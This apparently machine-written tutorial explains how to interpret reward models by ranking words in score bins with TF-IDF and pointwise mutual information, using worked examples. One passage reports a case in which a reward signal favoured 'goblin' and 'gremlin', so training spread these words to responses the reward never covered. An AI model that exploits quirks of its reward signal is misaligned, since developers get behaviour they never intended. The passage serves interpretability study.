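# Explaining a reward model with TF-IDF and pointwise mutual information word rankings

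## What a reward model outputs and how responses are sorted into reward bins

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people would tend to prefer. Developers of large language models use it as a stand-in for human judges because training requires more judgments than people can make by hand. The score alone doesn't show why a response was rated high or low. One quick way to look for reasons is to score many responses, sort them into groups with high, medium and low scores (reward bins), and list the words that stand out in each. The words can be ranked by TF-IDF or by pointwise mutual information (PMI). TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, multiplies a word's frequency in a text by a weight that is larger when fewer texts contain the word. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio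 between how often a word and a bin occur together and how often they would if they were independent.

How much such a list can tell anyone depends first on what the number means.

### Training on pairs

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train a reward model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, people mark the one they prefer, and a network learns to score the preferred response higher. The network is usually a language model. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers add a linear layer at the end, which turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single score. The raters only mark which response they prefer, so the network never receives a target score.

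The Bradley–Terry model turns such verdicts into something a network can learn from. It gives every item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score for prompt $x$ and response $y$, gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

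Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training then minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all the pairs, where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. A pair in which the chosen response leads by 1 adds a loss of 0.31; if it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. So the training pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the human verdict.

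*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's strong assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single scalar determines them, their probability depends only on the difference in rewards, and the pairs are independent, with no effects from individual annotators. Real preference data often violate these assumptions. A reward model still returns one number when the raters disagreed about what they were judging.

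The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 20 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the stronger point that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If $r(x,y)$ is replaced with $r(x,y)+c(x)$, the term $c(x)$ still cancels because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The training data therefore doesn't determine how high the scores for one prompt should be relative to the scores for another.

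Absolute scores are therefore hard to interpret. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* that the meaning of the scores is unclear outside a comparison. When Christian and colleagues scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, a reward model with two billion parameters gave "LOVE" 4.562 and "massacres" −9.312. The order is sensible, but zero doesn't separate good answers from bad ones, and an answer that scores 4.5 on another prompt isn't necessarily as good as "LOVE" is here.

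Some scorers (functions that give text a number, including toxicity classifiers and hand-written rules) produce scores that can be interpreted without a second response for comparison. Lambert contrasts Bradley–Terry reward models with outcome reward models, which learn from individual responses labeled correct or incorrect. An outcome reward model outputs the probability that a response is correct, so a score of 0.9 is meaningful on its own.

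### Why the contents of the score matter

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model generates responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The language model will therefore produce more of whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which training rewarded particular words. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI compared training outputs that contained either word with outputs from the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher, with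 a positive difference in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward had never applied. OpenAI calls the scorer only a "reward signal", so it may not have been a Bradley–Terry model, but training with any scorer that favors a word can increase the word's use.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) took language models that had been trained with RLHF to be less toxic and tried to infer the reward behind the change from the models' outputs. When they trained a model on an early, poorly determined estimate of that reward, its completions avoided toxic tokens but lost the topic, repeated themselves and broke off abruptly. Someone who could have seen what the estimate favoured would have had reason not to train on it.

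### From scores to counts

The analyst first chooses a set of prompts and responses. A word that appears in none of the responses cannot appear in any word list, however much it would affect the reward model's score. The analyst then runs each response through the reward model with its prompt, records the score, sorts the responses into bins by score, splits them into words and counts the words.

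There are two common ways to sort responses into bins by score. Equal-sized bins put the top third of the responses in the high bin, the next third in the medium bin and the rest in the low bin. Fixed thresholds put a response in the high bin if its score is at least some number chosen beforehand. Equal-sized bins are the safer default for a Bradley–Terry reward model because they depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores run from −1 to 4 and the fixed thresholds are 0 and 2. A second reward model that gives every response 3 points more encodes the same preferences, but its scores run from 2 to 7, so the same thresholds put every response in the high bin. Equal-sized bins would not change. They also make counts easy to compare, since each bin holds the same number of responses.

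The weakness of three equal-sized bins is that "low" only means low relative to the sample, so even if all 900 responses in a collection are excellent, 300 still go into the low bin. And if a scorer returns few distinct values, such as a rule that outputs 0 or 1, many responses tie, and the analyst can only split the ties arbitrarily.

Thresholds make more sense when the ends of the scale are defined. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked language models how motivated they were to do a task, on a scale of 0 to 100, and divided the answers into five levels at fixed points. They then lowercased the text, removed punctuation and very common words, and listed the 20 words with the highest average TF-IDF in each level. This is close to the procedure for reward bins, except that the scores are self-reports rather than a reward model's outputs. Because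 the question defines the ends of the scale, a cut at a given point has some meaning across tasks. But different levels would still hold largely different kinds of task, since task category alone accounted for 68% of the variance in the scores.

Bou and colleagues instead anchored their inferred reward to texts with toxicity labels, choosing one threshold on validation data and keeping it for the test. Their reward depended only on the completion, so it could not have a separate offset for each prompt. Even under these favourable conditions, its probabilities were consistently better calibrated for pairs than for single texts, and they judged it most reliable for comparisons. This is a reason to be cautious about any bin that pools single scores.

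Equal-sized bins do not cure the problem of prompt offsets. Take three prompts with three responses each:

| Prompt | Scores of its three responses | Scores after a shift for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 5, 4 | 1, 0, −1 |
| B | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| C | −4, −5, −6 | 1, 0, −1 |

Both columns of scores give the same preference probabilities for every pair the training could contain. If we pool all the responses and split them into thirds by the first column's scores, all of A's responses land in the high bin and all of C's in the low bin, so the word lists will mostly reflect what A and C were about. Within-prompt binning avoids this by ranking each response only against others to the same prompt, which here puts one response from each prompt in each bin. It needs several responses per prompt, and it discards differences between prompts, including any that reflect real quality. That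 loss is usually acceptable for a Bradley–Terry reward model, since the training never supervised those differences. OpenAI's comparison of outputs from the same task used the same reasoning.

Sorting responses into bins discards the size of the differences between their scores. With a boundary at 2.00, responses scoring 1.99 and 2.01 go into different bins, while responses scoring 2.01 and 5.01 share one. If the responses in each pair answered the same prompt, the model would predict a 50.5% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred in the first pair and a 95% chance in the second.

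Splitting the text into words loses more information. Lowercasing merges strings that a reward model may score differently. In the one-word test by Christian and colleagues, the same model scored "LOVE" 4.562 and "Love" 4.281. Word order is also lost, so "I am sorry" and "there is no need to be sorry" both count as a use of "sorry". The simplest count is the presence count, the number of responses in a bin that contain a word at least once. A response that repeats "step" twelve times adds only one to the count for "step", which keeps a single long answer from dominating the list.

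### An example with four words

In this example with invented numbers, an analyst has scored 900 responses and divided them into three bins of 300. The table shows how many responses contain each of four words.

| Word | High (300 responses) | Medium (300) | Low (300) | All (900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 |
| "step" | 150 | 90 | 60 | 300 |
| "sorry" | 15 | 45 | 120 | 180 |
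| "mitochondria" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Every response contains "the", so its presence doesn't distinguish the bins. "Step" appears in half of the high bin and a fifth of the low bin. "Sorry" is more common in the low bin, and the gap is larger: it appears in 40% of low-bin responses and 5% of high-bin responses, or 15 responses in the high bin. "Mitochondria" has the most lopsided split but the least evidence, since it appears in only three responses, all in the high bin. If responses were assigned to bins at random, all three would land in the high bin about 3.7% of the time, so among a thousand words this rare, about 37 would do so by chance.

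### Three questions about a word

A table like this invites three questions that need different evidence:

1. Which words accompany high scores in this sample?
2. Which words change the score?
3. What rule does the model apply?

Counting words shows which ones accompany high scores. In these 900 responses, "step" is one of them, though another set of prompts might give a different result.

Whether a word changes the score is a causal matter. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, set out the difference for attributes of a whole response, such as its sentiment. The obvious measurement is the average reward of responses with the attribute minus the average reward of those without it. Suppose, though, that the negative responses in a dataset also have more typos. The averages can then differ widely even if the reward model ignores sentiment altogether. Typos are here a confound,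 a property linked to both the attribute and the reward. What Reber and colleagues want instead is the average treatment effect,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big],$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of one response that differ in the attribute and in nothing else. Both versions answer the same prompt $X$, so any offset for that prompt cancels, just as it does in training.

For a single word, the nearest equivalent is a word removal test, which deletes or replaces the word and scores the response again to see whether the reward changes. If deleting "sorry" leaves a broken sentence, though, the score may change because the sentence is broken. Jiang and colleagues reject random word replacement for their own explanations because the edited text should stay grammatical and make sense. The goblin comparison involved no such edit. It held the task fixed, but outputs with goblins may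 also have been more playful throughout, and the reward signal was meant to encourage playfulness.

The rule is even harder to identify, because many rules fit the same scores. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) face this problem in *Learning from Failures*, where they infer a reward function from pairs of outputs. Each pair excludes the functions that order it wrongly, and many functions usually remain. An analyst with access to the reward model can exclude more by scoring any new text they choose, but more than one rule will still fit a finite number of scores.

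The row for "sorry" could reflect a rule that subtracts points for the word or one that subtracts points for refusing to help. If "sorry" occurs in this sample only in refusals, and every refusal contains it, the two rules can produce identical scores and therefore identical counts. Rewriting the refusals without the word would distinguish the rules, because the scores should rise under the first and stay the same under the second. If the scores stay the same, a rule against short answers might still explain the row as well as a rule against refusals, and only further edits that change the length could distinguish those two.

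## Ranking words by TF-IDF within score bins

TF-IDF comes from information retrieval, where a search system needs to know which words identify a document. A word that is frequent in one document and absent from most others does this well, while "the" does it badly. The measure multiplies two quantities:

$$\text{TF-IDF}(w,d)=\mathrm{TF}(w,d)\times\mathrm{IDF}(w)$$

Term frequency, $\mathrm{TF}(w,d)$, is the number of times word $w$ occurs in document $d$, which some analysts divide by the number of words in $d$. The classic inverse document frequency is $\ln(N/\mathrm{df}(w))$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $\mathrm{df}(w)$ is the number that contain $w$. A word that occurs in every document gets $\ln 1=0$ and drops out, however often it occurs. scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, part of a Python library for machine learning, uses a different formula by default:

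$$\mathrm{IDF}(w)=\ln\frac{1+N}{1+\mathrm{df}(w)}+1$$

The 1s inside the fraction prevent division by zero. The 1 added at the end gives a word that occurs in every document a weight of 1 instead of 0.

Before applying either formula to reward bins, the analyst has to decide what counts as a document, because the choice changes the word lists even when the counts are the same. A document can be a whole bin, with all its responses joined into one text, or a single response, with the weights averaged over each bin afterwards.

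### Each bin as one long document

With three bins as documents, $N=3$. In the example of 900 responses, "the", "step" and "sorry" occur in all three bins, so scikit-learn's formula gives each a weight of $\ln(4/4)+1=1$. Their scores in the high bin therefore equal their counts, which are 300, 150 and 15 if each response containing a word uses it once. "Mitochondria" occurs in only one bin, which raises its weight to 1.69 and its score to 5.08. It still ranks below "sorry", which is eight times as common in the low bin as in the high one. A mailing-list post, *The exact formula used to compute the tf-idf*, gives a smaller example, in which a word that occurs 1, 4 and 7 times in three short documents gets TF-IDF scores of 1, 4 and 7.

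The classic formula has the opposite problem. It gives "the", "step" and "sorry" a weight of zero and "mitochondria" a weight of $3\times\ln 3=3.30$. The high bin's list would contain only "mitochondria", which has almost no evidence behind it, and the low bin's list would be empty. With three documents, the IDF can take only three values, and in a large sample most words of interest occur at least once in every bin, which makes their IDF zero.

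Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, ran into this problem while preparing data for reward models. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 instructions in four roles: a researcher, a manager, a talk show host and a poet. They joined the answers from each role into one document per domain (Academy, Business, Entertainment, and Literature & Art) to see which words set each domain apart. Their version of the formula, $\ln((N+1)/\mathrm{df})+1$, gives 1.22 to every word that occurs in all four domains, so neutral words such as "use", "time", "data" and "like" scored highly. They removed the 100 top words across all the documents and drew word clouds from the 100 highest-scoring words left in each domain. In the main text they describe the removed words as the most frequent, and in the appendix as those with the highest TF-IDF. The difference hardly matters, because the two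 orders are nearly the same for words shared by all the domains.

Removing the top words makes the clouds more distinctive, but shared words further down remain and are still ranked by frequency. It can also remove words that matter, as in the reward example, where dropping the two most frequent words overall would delete "step" along with "the". The clouds in Cheng and colleagues' work mainly describe how ChatGPT writes when it plays a poet or a manager, because the domains came from these roles and not from reward scores. Cheng and colleagues interpreted the clouds as a rough picture of what people in each domain prefer.

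*Gender Inequality in English Textbooks Around the World* (2025) handles shared words more drastically. It compares two documents built from text segments around gendered keywords, takes the top 300 words from each, and deletes any word that appears in both lists. This rule would work poorly for reward bins, because a word can rank high in two bins and still be several times as common in one of them. The paper's printed formula, $\log(N/(1+\mathrm{df}))$, is also unsuitable for so few documents. With $N=2$, a word in both documents gets a negative weight and a word in only one gets zero, so no word can score above zero.

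A better repair is class-based TF-IDF, which *BERTopic* (2022) introduced for describing groups of documents on the same topic. It still joins each group into one document, but it bases the weight on how often a word occurs in total. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) writes this weight as

$$\ln\left(1+\frac{A}{f_w}\right)$$

where $A$ is the average number of words per group and $f_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in all the groups together. If every response in the example is 100 words long, $A$ is 30,000 and the weights are 3.54 for "the", 4.62 for "step" and 5.12 for "sorry". Shared words no longer have the same weight. But "the" still leads the high bin by 1,061 to 692 for "step", and the weight of "step" would be exactly the same if all 300 of its uses fell in the low bin.

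### Each response as a document

Treating each response as a document lets the IDF distinguish more finely between common and rare words. With $N=900$ responses, the IDF is $\ln(901/(1+\mathrm{df}))+1$. Each response in this example uses a word at most once, so a word's average TF-IDF in a bin is the share of the bin's responses that contain it, multiplied by its IDF. "Step" appears in half of the responses in the high bin and has an IDF of 2.10, so its average there is $0.5\times2.10=1.05$.

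| Word | IDF | High bin | Medium bin | Low bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "step" | 2.10 | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| "sorry" | 2.61 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 1.04 |
| "mitochondria" | 6.42 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

"Step" leads the high bin and "sorry" leads the low bin, as an analyst would hope. "Mitochondria" has by far the largest IDF, but averaging over 300 responses keeps it at the bottom. The top words score only slightly higher than "the", and that margin depends on counting each word at most once per response. If every use counted and each response used "the" ten times, "the" would score 10 and lead every bin. Presence counts prevent this, as does a list of words to ignore.

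The table also leaves out a step that scikit-learn applies by default, which rescales each document's weights so that their squares add up to 1. A response that contained only "the" and "step" would then give "step" a weight of 0.90. If the response also contained thirty other words with a weight of 3 each before rescaling, the weight of "step" would fall to 0.13. A word therefore counts for much more in a short response with few distinct words than in a long, varied one, which affects the averages if the bins differ in response length. When each bin is a single document, the rescaling multiplies all its scores by the same factor and doesn't change their order.

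Fixed thresholds often produce bins of unequal size, which also distort the ranking. Suppose 700 of the 900 responses are in the high bin and 100 are in each of the other two. A word found in half of the high responses and nowhere else has an IDF of 1.94 and an average of 0.97, just below "the". A word found in half of the low responses and nowhere else has an IDF of 3.87 and an average of 1.94. Both words are equally typical of their bins, but the one from the large bin scores half as much because it appears in more responses overall, which lowers its IDF.

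### No comparison between the bins

In the table for the 900 responses, "step" would score just as high in the high bin if it were equally common in the low bin, so its score doesn't show that it is characteristic of high responses. If we swapped the 90 medium responses that contain "step" with 90 low responses that don't, the word would appear in 150 high responses and 150 low ones, and would no longer separate the two bins. Its document frequency would still be 300 and its score in the high bin would still be 1.05, and the rest of the high bin's list would also stay the same.

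This is because the IDF depends only on how many responses contain a word, and the average depends only on the bin being scored. No step compares one bin's average with another's. scikit-learn's function accepts document labels but ignores them. The weighting also adds little when an analyst compares the scores by hand. For example, "step" scores 2.5 times as much in the high bin as in the low one, which is just 150 divided by 60.

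TF-IDF weights reflect how unevenly a word is spread across documents. *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (2026) derives forms of TF-IDF from a test for burstiness, the tendency of a word to be concentrated in some documents. In a simulation, a word's test statistic and its total TF-IDF had a correlation of 0.93. A bursty word may be concentrated in high-scoring responses, or in responses about a topic such as cell biology, whatever their scores.

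Martineau and Finin (2009) show in *Delta TFIDF* how TF-IDF can hide the property an analyst cares about. For a positive review of the film *City of Angels*, the top TF-IDF terms included "angels", "city of" and "maggie", which identify the film but not the reviewer's opinion of it. Words such as "good" and "terrible" have low IDF because they occur in so many reviews, and reviewers rarely repeat them within a review. Similarly, if most responses in a sample are polite, polite words may have low weights even if the reward model strongly favors them.

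Their remedy was to compute TF-IDF separately in the positive and negative reviews and subtract. For two groups of equal size, this reduces to the word's count in a document multiplied by

$$\log_2\frac{N_w}{P_w}$$

where $N_w$ and $P_w$ are the numbers of negative and positive reviews that contain the word. With the low bin as the negative group, "the" gets 0, "sorry" gets 3 and "step" gets −1.32. The top terms for the film review now included "exhilarating" and "well worth". A classifier that used these weights to separate positive from negative reviews was right 88.1% of the time, against 84.65% with plain counts and 82.85% with ordinary TF-IDF. So ordinary weighting did slightly worse than none. PMI also compares a word's frequency in a bin with its frequency elsewhere.

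*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) examines scores that language models gave to research articles. It uses chi-squared tests on word frequencies to look for differences linked to the score. To show the size of those differences, it reports the mean score of the articles that contain each word or short phrase, provided at least 25 articles do. It uses TF-IDF only to group the articles into 25 clusters by subject, a task that suits the measure. The same approach would work with reward scores.

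### Words for five levels of motivation

In a study of self-reported motivation by Nahum and colleagues, five language models each rated 1,305 tasks twice and explained every rating in a short text, which gave about 13,000 explanations. The researchers treated each explanation as its own document. Besides the usual cleaning, they removed numbers, words shorter than three letters and all variants of "motivation", then kept only adjectives and nouns. They fitted the IDF on all the explanations together, averaged the TF-IDF weights within each of the five levels, and dropped overlapping terms from the lists.

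The scores were self-reports, not rewards, and each model gave its rating in the same answer as the explanation meant to justify it. It would be odd for a model to call itself "eager" and then report a motivation of 10. A reward model scores text that it did not write, and that text usually doesn't explain why it should score well. Word lists from reward bins should therefore be harder to interpret than these.

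Even so, the lists overlap a good deal. "Task" is among the top five words at every level, presumably because the question asked about a task. "Provide", "assist", "information", "language" and "dont" each appear in four of the five lists. The low and medium lists share 14 of their 20 words. The clearest contrasts are between the highest and lowest levels. "Eager" and "happy" appear only at the very high level, and "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful" appear only at the very low level.

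Nahum and colleagues concluded that low motivation came with words of disinterest or inability, and high motivation with enthusiasm and practical terms such as "straightforward". They considered this a recognizably human way of talking about motivation. The contrast between the ends of the scale supports that as a description of the explanations. Their claim that interest, creativity and challenge consistently appeared as drivers of higher motivation has weaker support. "Interest" is only in the low list, and "interested" is in the medium and high lists but not the very high one. The tasks could also account for many of the words. The collection included 70 tasks that a model should refuse on ethical or legal grounds and 169 that required physical action, which would explain "illegal" and "physical" without any general link between those words and motivation. A comparison within one kind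 of task would test this.

### How preprocessing changes the list

A stopword list contains words, mostly grammatical ones such as "the" and "of", that an analyst removes from the text or the ranking. Removing these words after scoring the full responses doesn't change the reward scores, but it can change the ranked word list a great deal.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compared the words that Democrats and Republicans used in US Senate speeches on abortion. When they ranked words by the difference in their share of each party's speech, "to" came top for Democrats and "the" for Republicans, and a version of TF-IDF gave almost the same result. They argue that grammatical words dominate because they are frequent, and a frequent word can show a sizeable difference through sampling variation alone. Deleting stopwords doesn't solve this, because the next most frequent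 words move up, and "Senate" then looks like a Democratic word. It also removes "her", which matters in a debate about abortion. In a language model's responses, "I" and "not" could matter in the same way, since refusals tend to contain both.

General lists also miss words that are uninformative only in a particular collection. *Visual Exploration of Stopword Probabilities in Topic Models* (2025) gives the example of "coronavirus" in a collection of research on COVID-19. "Task" is another such word in the motivation lists. Analysts usually add these words by hand, which gives them much influence over what the final list seems to show. *Stop Words for Processing Software Engineering Documents* (2023) found that, on software engineering texts, general lists improved some evaluation measures and worsened others, while lists made for the field did better.

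It is safest to remove stopwords after ranking the words. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno, who proposed this for topic models. They had found that removing very frequent words improved the topics, while removing very rare ones made little difference. With TF-IDF, removing stopwords first also changes the weights of the remaining words if the software rescales each response's weights. Removing them from the finished list only shortens it, and the analyst can still see what was there.

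Part-of-speech filters keep only certain kinds of word. The filter in the motivation study produced a misleading ranking, with "capable" at the top of the list for very low motivation. The models had probably written "not capable", but the filter removed "not" because it is neither an adjective nor a noun. The filter also let through verbs such as "enjoy" and "explore", as well as "dont", which is "don't" without its apostrophe. For a reward model, a filter like this would hide any effect of pronouns, negation or hedges such as "perhaps", and the analyst would see no sign that anything was missing.

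Bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words, can restore some of the lost context. They separate "am sorry" from "be sorry", and "not capable" from "very capable", provided the analyst forms the pairs before removing stopwords. Each pair is rarer than the words in it, so it has a larger IDF and less evidence behind it. Pairs can also overlap, as "city of" and "of angels" did in the *City of Angels* list. Nahum and colleagues tried bigrams but went back to single words because so many of the phrases overlapped. That is reasonable for a short list of themes, but a few redundant phrases seem acceptable when the aim is to capture negated words.

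### Whether readers understand the list

A list can be accurate and still mean little to the person reading it. Alokaili, Aletras and Stevenson (2019), in *Re-Ranking Words to Improve Interpretability of Automatically Generated Topics*, tested this with topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection. They showed crowdworkers a newspaper article and six topics, each as a list of words, and asked which topic fit the article best. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The test used 48 articles and four ways to rank a topic's words:

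| Ranking | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word in the topic | 64% | 67% | 69% |
| That probability divided by its sum over all topics | 55% | 48% | 64% |
| Probability times IDF across documents | 73% | 70% | 72% |
| TF-IDF adapted to compare topics | 70% | 76% | 74% |

Weighting by IDF helped at every list length, and adding words to a list ranked by probability alone did not make up the difference. Readers did worst with the ranking based only on how exclusive a word was to the topic. For a topic about space and museums, it produced names such as "pincus", "abrams" and "downey", which are distinctive but give a reader almost no information about the topic.

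The ranking that did best with 10 and 20 words has TF-IDF in its name but a different formula:

$$\hat{\varphi}_{w,t}\,\ln\frac{\hat{\varphi}_{w,t}}{\left(\prod_{j=1}^{T}\hat{\varphi}_{w,j}\right)^{1/T}}$$

Here $\hat{\varphi}_{w,t}$ is the probability of word $w$ in topic $t$, and the denominator is the geometric mean of its probabilities in all $T$ topics, so this score does compare the groups. If we replace the probability with the share of responses containing the word, "step" scores 0.24 in the high bin, "the" scores 0 and "sorry" scores −0.05. In the low bin, "sorry" has the highest score, 0.41. The score is undefined for a word that is absent from a bin, such as "mitochondria", unless the analyst adds a small constant to the counts.

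Alokaili and colleagues also used the word lists as search queries and measured how well they retrieved documents on the topic. The results correlated strongly with the human ones (0.81 to 0.90). They report that Song and colleagues (2009) reached the opposite conclusion about the exclusivity ranking, but in that study a single annotator per task judged whether individual words were important. Matching a list to an article tests understanding more directly. It is still easier than interpreting a reward list, because the reader can see the article and one of the six answers is correct. Someone looking at "step" and "sorry" has no answers to choose from, and a list that is easy to read may make the wrong explanation easier to believe.

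## Ranking words by pointwise mutual information with a bin

Pointwise mutual information makes the comparison between bins that TF-IDF leaves out. For a word $w$ and a bin $b$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,b)=\log_2\frac{P(w,b)}{P(w)\,P(b)}$$

$P(w,b)$ is the share of all responses that contain the word and fall in the bin, $P(w)$ is the share that contain the word, and $P(b)$ is the share in the bin. If the word and the bin were independent, the top and bottom of the fraction would be equal and the PMI would be zero. Since $P(w,b)/P(w)$ is $P(b\mid w)$, the share of the word's responses that fall in the bin, the formula becomes

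$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,b)=\log_2\frac{P(b\mid w)}{P(b)}$$

A PMI of 1 bit means that a response with the word is twice as likely to be in the bin as a response in general, and −1 means half as likely. In the example of 900 responses, half of those with "step" are in the high bin, which holds a third of all responses. The PMI is therefore $\log_2 1.5=0.58$ bits.

| Word | High bin | Medium bin | Low bin |
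|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "step" | 0.58 | −0.15 | −0.74 |
| "sorry" | −2.00 | −0.42 | 1.00 |
| "mitochondria" | 1.58 | −∞ | −∞ |

"The" drops out of the ranking without a stopword list because the responses containing it split evenly across the bins. "Sorry" ranks first in the low bin. Its value of −2.00 in the high bin means that responses containing it fall in that bin a quarter as often as responses in general. An analyst who prints only the largest values for the high bin won't see this negative association.

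A word's PMI with bin $b$ is at most $\log_2(1/P(b))$, which it reaches when it occurs only in that bin. With three equal bins, this maximum is $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits. If fixed thresholds put 700 of the 900 responses in the high bin and 100 in each of the others, the maximum is 0.36 bits for the high bin and 3.17 bits for the low bin, so PMI values from different bins are no longer comparable.

### Rare words reach the ceiling

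"Mitochondria" ranks first in the high bin on the basis of only three responses. PMI depends on how a word's responses are split between the bins, not on how many there are. By chance, about 37 of every 1,000 words that occur in three responses would fall entirely in the high bin, and all of them would rank far above "step". The problem is worse for words that occur in a single response, because each one gets 1.58 bits in whichever bin that response falls.

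The usual fix is to require a minimum count. Monroe and colleagues doubt that this helps much. They cite a list in Levitt and Dubner's *Freakonomics* of the 20 girls' names that best signal highly educated parents. A name had to occur at least ten times to qualify, and the top five were Lucienne, Marie-Claire, Glynnis, Adair and Meira. They suspect that each of these names barely met the minimum. Reward bins have the same problem. If a word appears in ten responses, there is about a 7.5% chance that six or more of them are in the high bin, which gives the word at least 0.85 bits. Among 1,000 such words, about 75 would outrank "step" by luck.

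Smoothing works better. If the analyst adds 10 to every count in the table, "mitochondria" has a count of 13 in the high bin and 10 in each of the others. The high bin then holds 13/33 of the word's total count, and the word's PMI falls from 1.58 to 0.24. The PMI of "step" falls only from 0.58 to 0.54, so "step" now ranks first. A word that occurs only in the high bin has to appear in nine responses to rank above "step", and the chance of all nine being in that bin at random is about one in 20,000.

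Choosing the constant takes judgment. Adding 100 would cut the score of "step" to 0.32 and that of "sorry" in the low bin to 0.46, a large reduction for words with good evidence. In a sample a hundred times as large, adding 100 would barely change either score.

### Word lists for language-inference data

Researchers have used PMI lists most thoroughly on datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets, crowd workers read a sentence (the premise) and wrote three more (the hypotheses): one that was definitely true given the premise (labeled entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely not true (contradiction). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for traces of the workers' habits by ranking words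 by their PMI with each label, after adding 100 to the counts.

The lists were easy to interpret. In SNLI, the top words for entailment were "outdoors", "least", "instrument", "outside" and "animal", because annotators could quickly write a true sentence by replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least". The top words for neutral hypotheses, such as "tall", "sad" and "because", added unstated details. Those for contradiction included "nobody", "no" and "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" also ranked high for contradiction, probably as an artifact of the photographs behind the premises, many of which showed dogs. Some of these word choices may have come from the instructions, whose sample answer for entailment was "There are animals outdoors."

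Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether such clues were enough to predict the label. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, even though the task should be impossible without the premise. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

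The PMI lists account for only a small part of this. The top five contradiction words in SNLI each occur in 0.1% to 3.2% of contradictions, and together they cover at most 6.2%. The classifier must have relied mostly on words and word pairs further down the ranking. An analyst who reads the top five words for a reward bin may likewise see only a small part of what separates the bins.

They also split the test sets into "Easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" ones, which it got wrong. They tested three stronger models that also saw the premise, and the best scored 93.4% on Easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on Hard ones. The gap suggests the stronger models used the same clues as the classifier, although Hard examples may be harder for other reasons too, and 72.7% is still far better than guessing.

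A similar classifier would be a useful check on a reward model's word list. The analyst trains it on the words in two thirds of the responses, then has it predict the bins of the rest. If it is right only a third of the time, the list probably describes noise. If it does much better, the words carry information about the score in this sample, though the reward model may be responding to something else that correlates with them.

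Monroe and colleagues object to using classifiers to find partisan words, because a senator's party influences word choice, while a classifier models party as a function of word choice. The objection doesn't apply to reward scores, since a reward model computes the score from the text.

Later work used PMI lists to compare datasets. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) reports that negation words no longer marked the non-entailments in a dataset built from questions about films. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the top three contradiction words in sentences by lay writers were all negations, compared with only one of the top three in sentences by experts. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) added 50 to the counts and dropped words that occurred fewer than five times. It found that words for normality and good health marked contradictions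 in clinical text, presumably because the premises describe sick patients.

The label means the same thing in all these datasets, but the words associated with it depend on who wrote the text and what source material they used. A comparison of lists is therefore much easier to interpret than a single list. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) took about 3,000 examples from each dataset so that differences in size would not affect the comparison. For reward models, an analyst can also control for the text by having two models score the same responses, so any difference between the two sets of lists must come from the scores.

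### A test that takes frequency into account

When all the bins are the same size, $P(b)$ is the same for every word, and ranking by PMI is just ranking by $P(b\mid w)$. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, make this point about SNLI, whose three labels are balanced. In place of PMI with a cutoff for rare words, they use one statistic that takes in both the split and the number of occurrences:

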